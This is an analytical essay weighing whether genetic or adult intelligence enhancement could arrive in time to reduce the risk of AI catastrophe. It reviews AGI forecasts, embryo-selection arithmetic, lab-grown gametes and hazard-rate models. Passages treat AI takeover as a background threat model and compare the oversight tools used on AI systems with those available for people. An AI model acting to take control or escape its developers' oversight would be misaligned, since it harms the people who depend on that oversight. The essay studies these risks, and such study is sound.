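Benson-Tilsen needs more time than most of these forecasts allow, and he has long argued that there may be enough. TsviBT (2023), his post *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) a 3 to 10 per cent chance of arriving in the next 10 to 15 years, with a median of about 2075. He used AGI to mean a system that can change the world as humans have, by figuring out how to figure things out. He said he had almost no idea how much more understanding it would take to build one.

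Benson-Tilsen reasons that AGI needs more big ideas about intelligence, which come slowly, from a few exceptional thinkers building on one another. He thinks today's language models seem close to general intelligence because they have absorbed so many human ideas. They can combine these in new ways, within limits, but their concepts are mostly "in the data". A person who meets an unfamiliar problem can reshape an old concept or form a new one, which he thinks the models rarely do. In 2026 he still thought that copying mainly explained the rapid rise in AI's abilities. He also expected AI to speed up the most important AI research only a little, because he thought that research was limited by a shortage of ideas, which faster coding does not supply.

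Mathematical results from autumn 2026 are a hard test for this view. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median forecast of about 2054 for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. According to Todd, AI appears to have solved one of the prize problems in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent. Because humans had never solved these problems, the models had no human solution to copy.

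Benson-Tilsen has a possible answer, since he wrote in 2023 that AI developers optimise their systems for tasks with clear scores. Few things are easier to score than a proof, which is either valid or not, so a model can make many attempts and learn from the ones that work. A new proof may also be a long and ingenious combination of ideas that mathematicians already had. To distinguish that from concept formation, someone would have to look in the proofs for new concepts that mathematicians go on to use elsewhere, because the number of problems solved doesn't show the difference.

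But if combining known ideas is enough to solve problems that had stumped mathematicians for decades, it may also be enough to build much more capable AI. Patel's change of mind rests on this inference. AI has advanced quickly wherever results are easy to check, and much of AI research consists of running an experiment and seeing whether a score improves. The evidence for the inference is incomplete, though. METR's measure of acceleration also relies mostly on tests with clear goals and checkable answers, so it is weaker evidence about research whose quality takes years to judge, which is where Benson-Tilsen thinks the missing ideas lie.

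His 2023 forecast of at most 10 per cent by the mid-2030s now looks much too low. He now claims only that people should not be more than, say, 80 per cent sure of AGI within 15 years, which is easier to defend. Erdil's median of 2040 implies roughly even odds over nearly the same period, and he knew about the mathematical results when he arrived at it.

### Values for the calculation

A reasonable low value for P(C) is 5 per cent, which is the AI researchers' median answer and the bottom of Dalrymple's range. The middle value is 20 per cent, set a little above the researchers' mean to allow for how fast AI has advanced since 2023. The high value is 50 per cent, which is Irving's figure.

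Readers as pessimistic as Yudkowsky will find 50 per cent too low, but raising it to 95 per cent would less than double the chance that the programme averts a catastrophe. Errors in the low estimate can matter far more, since replacing 5 per cent with the tournament's one in a million would divide that chance by about 50,000.

The table gives the probability that, if a catastrophe happens, humanity will have passed the point of no return by the end of each year. The figures are judgements informed by the forecasts above, and no forecaster has published them in this form.

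| | 2030 | 2035 | 2045 | 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | 60% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| **Slow** | 15% | 30% | 50% | 70% |

The fast spread follows the AI Futures Project's forecast, with some delay because people may slow development and because control might not be lost as soon as the technology exists. It puts a tenth of catastrophes after 2045, mainly to allow for a halt that lasts for years and then fails. The slow spread puts the median catastrophe five years after Erdil's median date for full automation. It puts 30 per cent of catastrophes after 2060 to allow for the possibility that Benson-Tilsen is right about the missing ideas.

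## Estimating whether enhancement works and arrives in time

Under the slow spread, 30 per cent of catastrophes come after 2060, compared with 5 per cent under the fast spread. Enhanced people who are ready by 2060 can avert only these later catastrophes. P(E|C), the chance that enhancement works in time, therefore depends heavily on both whether anyone can produce such people and how long that takes.

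A technique has to work, add enough IQ points and reach enough families. The children then have to grow up, and some of them have to be doing relevant work before the point of no return. Let W mean that the technique works by a given date, G that its gain is large enough, N that enough people have it, and T that they grow up and contribute in time. Then

P(E|C) = P(W|C)·P(G|C,W)·P(N|C,W,G)·P(T|C,W,G,N).

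An estimate has to follow one technique through all four terms. Otherwise it could combine the high W of embryo selection with the larger gain from lab-grown eggs and sperm, and give a high probability for a technique that doesn't exist. Embryo selection is already on sale, so W is almost certain for it, but its gain is far below the 30 points that strong enhancement requires. Lab-grown eggs and sperm could lead to gains that large, but nobody has yet grown mature human ones from stem cells.

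### What embryo selection adds

A couple's embryos differ because each inherits a random half of each parent's DNA. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* explains that the genetic variance among siblings is half the variance in the whole population. A couple choosing among their own embryos cannot use the other half, which lies between families.

Let *r* be the accuracy of the polygenic score, meaning the number of standard deviations by which intelligence rises, among siblings, for each standard deviation of the score. Half the variance means a spread 1/√2 times as wide, so the predicted IQs of one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 15 × *r*/√2. The best of *n* embryos will on average be *i*(*n*) standard deviations above the mean, where *i*(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* random draws from a bell curve. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54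 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The expected gain is

gain ≈ *i*(*n*) × 15 × *r*/√2.

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, expected selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their work, reports that they assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 points among a couple's embryos. In their simulation of ten million couples, the best of ten embryos was 11.5 points above a randomly chosen one. The formula gives the same answer if *r* is 0.707, meaning the score predicts half the variation in intelligence. The blogger expected scientists to find the relevant genes within five to ten years.

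Ten years on, the scores are much better but still well short of that. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs* (Lin, Procopio and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best score predicts 11 per cent of the variation in cognitive ability among unrelated people. A newer commercial score predicts 16 per cent. Its makers also tested it on 4,642 pairs of British siblings, where *r* was 0.36. The siblings' ability was measured with only 13 questions, so luck had a large effect on their results. Correcting for this, and adding data from American children, raises *r* to 0.45. The correction is reasonable, because an embryo's genes affect its later ability and not its luck on the day of a test. But the makers have kept their method secret, so outsiders cannot check the score.

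The table shows the expected gain in IQ points for three levels of accuracy: a public score from 2022, the commercial score after correction, and the score that Shulman and Bostrom imagined.

| Embryos | *r* = 0.22 | *r* = 0.45 | *r* = 0.707 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 12.0 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.6 | 15.5 | 24.3 |

Sceptics and enthusiasts disagree less about these numbers than their tone suggests. *Science fictions*, a sceptical essay, estimates that ten embryos could yield at most about 6 points. *How to Make Superbabies*, which advocates far more ambitious engineering, also gives 6 points for ten embryos, 10.5 for a hundred and 11.5 for two hundred. The sceptical ceiling is based on test results that contain measurement error, which may be why the corrected commercial score seems to exceed it. The remaining dispute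 is over a point or two, and none of these figures is close to 30.

Advertised numbers can look larger. Nucleus Genomics, an American company, sells embryo screening that includes predictions of intelligence (CBS News, *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*, 2026). Its model projects a 14.3-point IQ difference among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. If that is the gap between the lowest and highest, the best embryo is only about 7 points above the average one, as the formula predicts. Live Science (2026) reports that no agreed standard sets how accurate a score must be before clinics use it, and that little compels companies to name the studies behind their services. According to Porneso's *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (2026), professional bodies have called the companies' promises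 premature and reckless.

Real couples would gain less than the table shows. A typical IVF cycle yields about five embryos, and the best one may not survive freezing or implant. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* modelled these losses for two groups of real patients, using the scores available in 2016. A theoretical gain of about 3 points from ten embryos shrank to between 0.4 and 0.7. The commercial score is also less accurate outside the population that supplied its data, keeping about two-thirds of its strength among African Americans and about 60 per cent among East Asian Americans.

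### From seven points to fifty

More embryos will not close the gap, because at an accuracy of 0.45 a couple would need roughly four billion embryos for the best one to be 30 points above their average. Strong enhancement needs a way to accumulate gains, and the best-known proposal is iterated embryo selection. A laboratory would pick the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos, and repeat. *Choose the best of your virtual children* quotes Shulman and Bostrom's estimate that the cells could mature within six months. If each round added seven points, five rounds would add 35 in about two and a half years, with no child born until the end.

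Benson-Tilsen's figure of 50 points rests on similar arithmetic. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, he starts from a score that predicts more than 12 per cent of the variation in IQ and rounds its correlation with IQ down to one-third. Raising the score by ten standard deviations would then raise IQ by 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. Choosing the best of ten embryos raises the score by only 1.1 standard deviations. With the newer commercial score, the same ten-standard-deviation increase would raise IQ by 67 points.

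That calculation assumes that intelligence keeps rising linearly with the score far beyond the range of the people who supplied the data. Nobody alive has a score ten standard deviations above average. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who doubts the whole strategy, warns that studies of the existing population cannot reliably show what happens at such extreme scores. Variants that each help a little might interfere with one another in combination, or cause harm too rare to notice in ordinary people. The true gain could be well below 50 points, and nobody would know until the children were old enough to test.

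Iterated selection also requires eggs and sperm made from stem cells, and 2026 brought progress on both. The company Conception announced that it had turned blood cells into stem cells, and the stem cells into miniature ovaries containing early human eggs. But Conception's *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026) acknowledges that these eggs are not yet mature. In 2016, its collaborator Katsuhiko Hayashi made mouse eggs that produced healthy pups, and a decade later the human version is still at an early stage.

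Work on growing sperm is also incomplete. In July a team at the University of Pennsylvania reported growing immature human sperm cells from stem cells, using tissue transplanted into the kidneys of live mice. After six months the human cells had become spermatogonia, the cells from which sperm eventually develop. EARA's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice* adds that some had begun the cell division that leads to sperm, but none finished it. Eoin Whelan, one of the researchers, said clinical use was still a long way off (文, 2026, *实验室培养精子*). The team suspects that mouse tissue cannot give human cells all the signals they need, so the next step is to try human supporting cells. Others claim to have gone further, but *Male infertility and the premature commercialisation of in vitro spermatogenesis* (Delange, 2026) describes remaining scientific and safety problems.

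A different method has already produced human eggs that sperm can fertilise. *Creados óvulos humanos fecundables a partir de células de la piel* (Vazquez, 2026) reports preliminary work that put the nucleus of a skin cell into a donated egg whose own nucleus had been removed, the technique used to clone Dolly the sheep. This might help an infertile woman have a genetically related child, but each new egg uses up a donated one, so the method would not supply the thousands of eggs that heavy selection needs.

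Benson-Tilsen thinks the main bottleneck is the epigenome, the chemical marks that control which genes are active. Eggs and sperm carry particular marks, and an embryo without them may not develop properly even if its DNA is perfect. Biologists do not fully understand which marks are necessary or how to restore them. Researchers have to solve this problem before any method that passes human cells through repeated laboratory steps can safely produce a child.

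Editing could in principle avoid the need for so many embryos. Researchers have edited human embryos at the single-cell stage, but thousands of genetic variants influence intelligence, each with a tiny effect. Millidge lists reliable editing at many places at once among the major unsolved problems. Gwern notes that editing requires knowing which variants cause the difference, whereas selection can use variants that merely sit near the causal ones. A laboratory that can repair one disease gene is therefore still far from being able to add 30 IQ points.

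### How many people would be enough

The number of people needed depends on how large the gain is. If IQ followed the same bell curve everywhere, about 3.4 million people alive today would score 150 or more. Ten thousand enhanced children who averaged 150 would equal only 0.3 per cent of that group, so they would have to be valuable for some other reason, such as choosing to work on AI safety.

Benson-Tilsen wants to produce people seven standard deviations above average in intelligence, an IQ of 205, whom the world does not already have. A larger cohort would make it more likely that some children reach that level, because they would still vary. If the enhanced group averaged 150 and most of the normal variation remained, roughly one in 50,000 would reach 205. He also wants large numbers because wisdom, creativity and persistence may be harder to select for than intelligence, and he hopes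 that some of the children will have those qualities by chance.

Weak enhancement needs far more users. In one of Benson-Tilsen's examples, a tenth of the population gains 7.5 IQ points, or half a standard deviation. People with an IQ of at least 160 become about seven times as common among users and about 1.6 times as common overall. But a tenth of the population would be very high uptake for any reproductive technology. Gwern doubted that IVF would ever account for more than about 10 per cent of Americans, because it is so burdensome.

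Money might not be what limits a stronger method. Millidge guesses that it would cost $100,000 a child, about the price of IVF with a surrogate mother today. At that price, a trillion dollars a year would pay for ten million children, and a programme of 10,000 children would cost a billion dollars. Law and parental choice seem harder to overcome. Several of the largest jurisdictions prohibit embryo editing for reproduction, and Shulman and Bostrom expected iterated selection to appeal less to parents because the child would be less closely related to them. Even today, most embryo selection customers do not simply choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ, according to the interview *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*.

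### The wait for children to grow up

Millidge expects the technology to take 15 to 30 years to be ready for wide use. The children would then need at least 20 years to start making meaningful contributions, and some more years to solve particular problems. His total is at least 40 to 50 years, which puts the benefits in the last decades of the century.

Millidge may allow more development time than a smaller programme would need. He imagines millions of births a year, which would require artificial wombs, and no laboratory has yet kept an animal in one from fertilisation to birth. A programme for a few thousand families could use ordinary pregnancies. If it had a working method in ten years and the first children were born in 2037, they would turn 20 in 2057 and 25 in 2062. On this optimistic schedule, 2060 is a fair date for the first enhanced researchers. On Millidge's figures, they would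 start between 2061 and 2076.

Benson-Tilsen therefore understates the problem in conceding that reproductive methods are almost useless if AI able to take over the world arrives within 15 years. A brilliant generation born today would still be children in 2041, or would barely have begun to contribute, and the method for producing them does not exist. About 86 per cent of catastrophes on the fast spread, and about 42 per cent on the slow one, come before the end of 2041. On the optimistic schedule, enhancement would also arrive too late to avert the catastrophes of the following two decades.

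A forecast that powerful AI will arrive late is not quite enough to show that enhancement would arrive in time. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) agrees that strategies with slow returns are worth most when AI is slow to arrive, but argues that AI takeover is less likely in those futures, because institutions have more warning and safety researchers have had longer to work. This is another reason P(E|C) is lower than the chance of timely enhancement across all futures. In Forethought's "long" scenario, AI automates its own research by 2045, when a child born in 2037 would be eight.

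### Whether adult methods would be faster

Making adults more intelligent would avoid the 20-year wait, and the people treated could already be experts in AI. Benson-Tilsen accepts this argument and says he would probably join an adult programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project if one existed. Without one, he expects adult methods to take decades too, because nobody knows what to change in an adult brain.

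For the genetic route, researchers can find useful variants by comparing living people, because billions already carry different combinations. No comparable data exist for adult treatments. Researchers would have to treat a volunteer and wait months or years for one result. Even that result would be hard to interpret, because practice improves scores on intelligence tests. Animal tests can show whether a treatment is safe but not whether it raises human intelligence. Ten two-year experiments, each depending on the last, would take 20 years, about as long as raising a child.

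The individual methods also have problems. In the *Overview*, Benson-Tilsen gives an optimistic maximum gain of two or three standard deviations for gene editing in adult brains, because many cells would not receive the edits and the brain's most flexible years are over. Two standard deviations would only just qualify as strong enhancement. Implants that link parts of the brain currently offer fewer than 10,000 connections, and he thinks a large effect would need more than a million. Today's electrodes also kill more neurons than they record.

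Delange (2026), in *Human brain tissue grows and connects inside engineered mice*, reports that lumps of human brain tissue grew in mice bred without a cerebral cortex and connected with their nervous systems. This makes it more plausible that transplanted neurons can join an existing brain. However, the missing cortex left the tissue an empty space to fill, which a healthy adult doesn't have. The result also doesn't show that the connected tissue improves thinking.

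Benson-Tilsen's case shows that adult methods are uncertain, but they could be worth as much as genetic ones even if they were less likely to succeed. If an adult method were ready in 2045 and enhanced children became researchers in 2060, the adult method would be in time for more catastrophes. On the fast spread, 10 per cent of catastrophes come after 2045 and 5 per cent after 2060. On the slow spread, the figures are 50 and 30 per cent. If the two methods were equally effective, the genetic route would therefore be worth more only if it were more than about twice as likely to succeed. Benson-Tilsen probably believes it is that much more likely, although he says he could easily be wrong.

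### How much a halt could help

A halt could give the children time to grow up, but only if it began before dangerous AI existed and lasted more than 30 years, into the 2060s. Demand for a halt grew in 2026, but there is very little evidence that one would last that long. In Gan's model of two rivals, cooperation fails within three years.

The earlier illustration, with a 20 per cent chance of a halt, gave a P(H|C) of about 11 per cent. If half of those halts held until 2060, about 5 or 6 per cent of catastrophes would follow a halt that lasted that long. If only one in ten did, the figure would be about 1 per cent. The fast spread puts 5 per cent of catastrophes after 2060, which is already a fairly generous allowance for halts, so multiplying its figures by a separate probability of a halt would count the same uncertainty twice.

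### The hazard-rate calculation

Benson-Tilsen has a simpler way to estimate what speed is worth. He uses a hazard rate, the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If the hazard rate for catastrophic AI is *h* every year, the chance of reaching year 40 safely is (1 − *h*)⁴⁰. Suppose that enhancement makes the world safe in year 40 instead of year 50. The reduction in risk is the chance that catastrophe would have come between those years:

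(1 − *h*)⁴⁰ − (1 − *h*)⁵⁰.

At a hazard rate of 5 per cent, the world has a 12.9 per cent chance of reaching year 40 and a 7.7 per cent chance of reaching year 50, so the benefit is 5.2 percentage points. He also tries 10 per cent, which he calls extremely aggressive, and gets about 1 point. The table extends his calculation to higher rates.

| Yearly hazard | Even chance of catastrophe by about | Benefit in percentage points | Benefit as odds |
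|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | year 14 | 5.2 | 1 in 19 |
| 10% | year 7 | 0.96 | 1 in 104 |
| 20% | year 3 | 0.012 | 1 in 8,400 |
| 30% | year 2 | 0.00006 | 1 in 1.6 million |

Doubling the annual hazard from 5 to 10 per cent divides the benefit by about five, and doubling it again to 20 per cent divides the remaining benefit by about 80. At 30 per cent, gaining the decade helps in only about 6 cases in 10 million, because the world has to survive 40 years before the programme can help, with a 70 per cent chance of surviving each year.

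The benefit also shrinks when the hazard is very low, because catastrophe is then likely to come after year 50, if it comes at all. Among constant hazard rates, the benefit of gaining the decade peaks at 8.2 percentage points, when the hazard is about 2.2 per cent a year. *The benefit of intervening sooner* has a similar pattern, in which starting the plan in year 10 instead of year 15 saves 1.8 percentage points at a 5 per cent hazard and 3.1 at 3 per cent.

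Someone who expects powerful AI in 2028 need not accept the bottom row. A constant hazard of 30 per cent a year implies near certainty that AI will arrive within 20 years, and few people who expect it soon are that sure. Those who are unsure of the rate have to average the benefits across several rates, and most of the total will come from the lowest ones.

Like his more detailed model, this calculation assumes that the arrival of AI would certainly cause catastrophe and that the arrival of enhancement would certainly prevent it, so all the figures in the table are upper limits. If AI had only a one-in-five chance of causing catastrophe, and enhanced people had a one-in-two chance of averting it, the 5.2 points would fall to about 0.5. The calculation also assumes that the programme gains ten years and that the world becomes safe in year 40. If the first enhanced researchers start work in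 2060 (year 34), they have six years to make the world safe.

### Values for P(E|C)

The table below gives one set of estimates for a large programme that starts now. The children have to gain at least 30 points and be born by about 2040. The estimates are judgements, and a reader can replace any of them.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic technique works in time for those births | 10% | 30% | 60% |
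| Gain is large enough | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Enough families use it | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Children are at work before the point of no return | 5% | 17.5% | 30% |
| **Genetic route** | **0.05%** | **1.8%** | **13%** |
| Equally strong adult method is in wide use by 2045 | 0.5% | 4% | 10% |
| Point of no return comes after 2045 | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| **Adult route** | **0.05%** | **1.2%** | **5%** |
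| **Either route: P(E\|C)** | **0.1%** | **3%** | **17%** |

The low and high timing figures come from the fast and slow spreads, and the middle figures are their averages. All of these figures rest on the assumption that some people in an able cohort of thousands would freely choose to work on AI. The chance that the genetic technique works has a wide range because researchers have taken ten years to get from the first lab-grown mouse eggs to immature human ones, but money and attention could speed up the remaining work. The low column combines several pessimistic guesses, so its overall estimate is lower than most people who accept any one of those guesses would give.

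Whether biology or time limits enhancement more depends on the AI forecast. With the middle values for the biology and the number of families, the genetic technique has about a 10 per cent chance of producing enough strongly enhanced children. Raising that chance to certainty would multiply the value of the genetic route by nearly ten. Under the fast spread, delaying every catastrophe until after 2060 would multiply that value by 20, so a lasting halt would help more than any laboratory breakthrough. Under the slow spread, the same delay would multiply it by only about three, so the laboratory work would matter more.

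## Estimating whether smarter people would change the outcome

If the technique works and a few thousand strongly enhanced adults are at work before the point of no return, the chance of rescue, P(A|C,E), and the chance of backfire, P(B|not C), both depend on what those adults do. These probabilities need separate estimates because the same people might prevent a catastrophe in one future and cause one in another, such as a future where only a lack of ideas had kept anyone from building dangerous AI.

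### Four ways they might help

The most direct way for smarter people to help is to solve alignment. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen argues that extra intelligence helps more with this kind of problem than with causing harm. He thinks that building an AI that kills everyone takes less understanding than building one that serves people well, just as cutting a patient open takes less understanding than performing surgery. Careful builders also have to get the dangerous step right the first time, so they depend much more on thinking than careless builders, who can learn by trial and error until a failure is catastrophic.

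But even with a solution on paper, somebody would still have to build the aligned AI. Benson-Tilsen points this out in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, where he collects the arguments against his own position, and adds that building it would probably take advances in raw capability as well as in safety. Without a halt, the enhanced researchers would be racing against people with an easier task.

Smarter people might help keep a halt on AI development in force. Benson-Tilsen expects a more intelligent society to be richer and more stable, with more resources for monitoring AI research and with governments that are better able to negotiate treaties. He also expects that if everyone can get the technology, the majority who don't want dangerous AI will become better at restraining the few who would build it anyway. This would require very wide uptake, because a few thousand enhanced people would be a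 tiny minority of voters and officials.

Wide uptake matters even more for his third route, which is to weaken the motive for building risky AI. He argues that nobody would need to gamble on AI if "millions of geniuses" were already supplying the cures and prosperity people want from it. A programme of ten thousand children would fall far short of that. He also suspects that bullying, stifling schools and a lack of peers drive some gifted children towards AI research, and that they would be less isolated if there were more of them. He doesn't know whether this is true of 4 or 40 per cent of AI researchers.

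The last route is to make AI researchers see the danger. Benson-Tilsen compares seeing it to the fear people feel of a needle that has just been in an HIV-positive patient. Anyone who understands how the virus spreads will pull their arm away, even though they can't see it. He thinks sufficiently intelligent AI researchers would feel the same fear about what they were building. Those who didn't would find it harder to dismiss warnings from people who were clearly smarter and knew more about AI. This route needs some respected people in the right places, but it doesn't need a finished theory of alignment. If the enhanced generation grew up only a few years before the point of no return, it might be the only route with time to work.

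The behaviour of people who are already very intelligent is some evidence that smarter people would not change the outcome. A commenter on *part 2*, who assumed his own IQ was 145, estimated that 11 million people score higher and that almost none of them are doing anything about the risk from AI. (He revised the number to between 1 million and 7.5 million after another reader questioned his assumptions.) Ten years ago they might never have thought about AI, but that no longer explains their inaction. He concluded that strategic competence, meaning good judgement about which problems matter, has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. Benson-Tilsen replied that he was still thinking it through. He expected to keep valuing enhancement highly, but also to place high value on influencing other traits and the culture in which enhanced children would grow up. His hope that smarter researchers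 would become alarmed may still be right about people far above 145, but the inaction of people around that level is discouraging.

### The reversal test

Benson-Tilsen also has a much shorter argument, adapted from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on enhancement. The reversal test is a check for bias in favour of the way things already are. Anyone who thinks that more of something would be bad has to say whether less of it would be good, and if not, why the present amount happens to be the best one. Benson-Tilsen applies it in three steps:

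1. Making people less intelligent would not lower the risk from AI.
2. The present level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the level at which the risk is lowest.
3. So making people more intelligent would probably lower the risk.

He jokingly calls this a proof, then says it isn't one. The weak point is the first step, because a species too dull to invent computers would face no danger from AI, so the risk must be smaller at some lower level of intelligence. His answer is more plausible if people suddenly became less intelligent today, because they would inherit the chips and published research and carry on with less understanding of both. But they would also make slower progress. Someone who believes that cleverness drives AI forward can answer that lower intelligence would reduce the risk, and for that person the test gives no reason to want more intelligence.

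Even if the first step is right, the conclusion is only that greater intelligence would reduce the risk, and a reduction of one in a billion would satisfy that. The test also treats intelligence as changing for everyone at once, whereas the programme would create a small group of people far more intelligent than the rest.

Benson-Tilsen himself raises another objection in *part 2*. Laws, professions and social norms have adapted to the people who now exist, and whatever ability society has to control dangerous technology is part of that adaptation. A rapid change in intelligence could break it, even if a more intelligent society would be safer once it had adapted. The present level of intelligence might then be the safest for now because society has adapted to it, a possibility that the second step rules out.

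### How they might make things worse

*Part 2* is an exercise in doubt. Benson-Tilsen doesn't believe some of its arguments, but he says others give him "some real pause". He also makes the exercise harder by assuming that anyone can have the technology, because he thinks restricting it to good people would be impractical and wrong.

He divides research on AI capabilities into "Red" research, which scales up ideas that already work in huge training runs, and "Blue" research, which looks for new ideas. He expects Blue research to gain most from enhancement because a shortage of difficult ideas is what slows it down. Blue research is also harder to police, since a government can find a data centre by its chips and electricity supply but cannot easily find a theorist with an ordinary computer.

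Red research would gain less from better ideas, but it has the money to recruit people who have them. Enhanced children would grow up hearing warnings about AI, but so did many of the people who now take jobs at AI companies. *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) notes that Greg Brockman, Wojciech Zaremba and John Schulman, all members of OpenAI's founding team, had competed in the science Olympiads, the international contests for gifted school students. Three examples are not enough to estimate a recruitment rate, but they show that AI companies already draw on the pool of talent the programme is meant to enlarge.

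Regulation would gain least from smarter people. Benson-Tilsen thinks it depends mostly on explaining the danger, giving people time to absorb it and getting busy governments to agree, none of which smarter people would speed up much. He compares the contest between researchers and regulators to tax evasion and media piracy, where enforcement can fail suddenly once the evaders get far enough ahead.

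He also thinks alignment research benefits less from extra intelligence than capabilities research does. Capabilities researchers can run many experiments, see immediately what works, and combine their ideas with other people's. Alignment researchers often can't test an idea on the kind of AI that matters, because it doesn't exist yet, and they may have to understand every known obstacle before they can see where to look. Their work also takes patience, humility and a habit of looking for flaws in one's own ideas, which he thinks have less to do with IQ.

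Whether enhancement raises or lowers the risk therefore depends partly on the size of the gain. Giving many people a few points each would produce more competent engineers, which helps capabilities research, while alignment benefits mainly from a few people of extraordinary ability. So his argument is weakest for the embryo selection now on sale, which offers a gain of perhaps seven points.

Some of his worries are about who would use the technology. If most governments discouraged it, the families and countries that went ahead might be those most inclined to ignore rules, including rules about AI. An early cohort might form a close community that makes the same mistakes together, or grow overconfident from always being smarter than the people around them. AI developers or rival governments might also hurry to finish before the enhanced generation could overtake or stop them, which could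 cause harm before any enhanced child had grown up.

### An older dispute about intelligence and catastrophe

In 2008, before the present alarm over AI, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu warned that cognitive enhancement would speed up science and so put weapons of mass destruction within reach of more people. Even if only a tiny fraction of people wanted to use them, a large population would be bound to include someone who did. They concluded that the growth of knowledge needed to be matched by moral enhancement, meaning drugs or genetic changes that make people more altruistic and just.

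In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) defend the premise that harming is easier than helping. They give the example of a driver, who could kill several people on any day but hardly ever has the chance to save as many. They also compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if someone removes one card. They include AI among the technologies that could let perhaps millions of people destroy life on Earth.

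Critics mostly replied that holding back intelligence is dangerous too. Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, gives the example of climate change, which might become irreversible unless more able scientists solve it. She adds that moral enhancement needs a great deal of new science, so slowing science would delay it. Gordon and Ragonese also make this point in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*.

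John Harris, in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, argues that becoming more moral consists largely of thinking better. Persson and Savulescu answer that people often know what is right but fail to do it, and that someone can realise racism is false without losing every xenophobic reaction. Adam Carter and Emma Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014), doubt that anyone can pursue cognitive and moral enhancement separately, because thinking well already involves some moral goods.

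The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Persson and Savulescu say that they want cognitive and moral enhancement to proceed together, and that they claimed only that faster science is worse "in one respect".

AI changes their argument because people could cause the harm without malice. Benson-Tilsen says most leaders of AI companies don't want everyone to die, so a kind person with a mistaken theory could cause the catastrophe. Cognitive enhancement might help that person correct the theory, which moral enhancement would not do.

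Benson-Tilsen and the philosophers Persson and Savulescu start from almost the same premise, that harm is easier than help, but draw opposite conclusions. Persson and Savulescu conclude that more power is dangerous, while Benson-Tilsen concludes that help must be what needs the extra brainpower. Which conclusion holds for AI depends on what currently prevents a catastrophe. If a catastrophe needs only more chips and money, smarter people would do little to hasten it and could make a real difference to safety. If it needs new ideas, smarter people might hasten it by coming up with them.

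Benson-Tilsen thinks AI may come late enough for enhanced children to grow up because he believes that ideas needed to build it are still missing. But those children might grow up to supply the ideas. His belief therefore raises both P(E|C) and the probability that enhancement backfires, and an estimate that includes the benefit of late AI but not this risk will be too favourable.

### Whether enhanced people would share human aims

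Beren Millidge objects that enhanced people would themselves be a harder alignment problem than AI. A developer can read much of an AI's reasoning, pause it, restore an earlier version, copy it for experiments and control everything it learns from, but nobody can do any of this to a person. A researcher studying how a genetic change affected character would have to wait about 20 years for each result, and every child would turn out differently, so success with one would not carry over to the next. Millidge concludes that if people can't align AI with all these advantages, they have "no hope" with enhanced humans.

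He adds that we already know how badly people can behave. Some intelligent people are sociopaths, and power corrupts many who are not. If a tenth of an enhanced generation turned out to be plotting to take over, he asks, would society execute them, imprison them or try to brainwash them? He grants that society would have more warning than with AI, since it would have 10 to 20 years to prepare after the first births.

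Yudkowsky and Soares take the opposite view on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, relying on their claim that humans come "pre-aligned". Millidge considers how easily someone could correct a mind that had gone wrong, while Yudkowsky and Soares consider how far wrong it is likely to be at the start. An AI could be easier to correct and still be more dangerous if its aims started far from human ones and nobody noticed in time.

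Millidge disputes the starting point too. He thinks the morals people most want AI to have are largely cultural and passed on through language, and that language models already understand them well. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that understanding human values is different from being moved by them. A human sociopath can do the first without the second, which supports their case about AI and Millidge's case about people.

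The disagreement also depends on scale. Millidge imagines up to ten million births a year and IQs that might reach the 300s, and expects the rest of humanity to come to depend on the newcomers' decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a team. They accept that it is reasonable to fear a power grab, but think the risk is manageable if the people start out visibly altruistic, the gains come slowly and the institution they work in has good incentives. Those safeguards suit a hand-picked group but fit badly with Benson-Tilsen's open access, under which nobody may select families for their altruism or assign their children to an institution.

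A few thousand people with IQs around 150 seem unlikely to take over, since millions of people already score that high and have not banded together to rule everyone else. Millidge's worry is more serious if there are more enhanced people, or if their intelligence is further above the existing range. A dictatorship of enhanced people would be terrible, but it would not in itself be an AI catastrophe, so Δ leaves it out. Anyone deciding whether to fund the programme should weigh it separately.

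### What very able people go on to achieve

Nobody can observe strongly enhanced people, but psychologists have followed people who reached similar levels of ability naturally. Julian Stanley began the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001) describe it as a planned 50-year study of more than 6,000 participants in five cohorts, most of them identified through standardised tests taken at about age 12 or 13.

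Vanderbilt University (2014) reported on about 320 of the ablest participants at age 38. Of these, 44 per cent held doctorates, including medical and law degrees, compared with 2 per cent of the general population. About 11 per cent had tenure (a permanent academic post). Together they had produced 392 refereed publications in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

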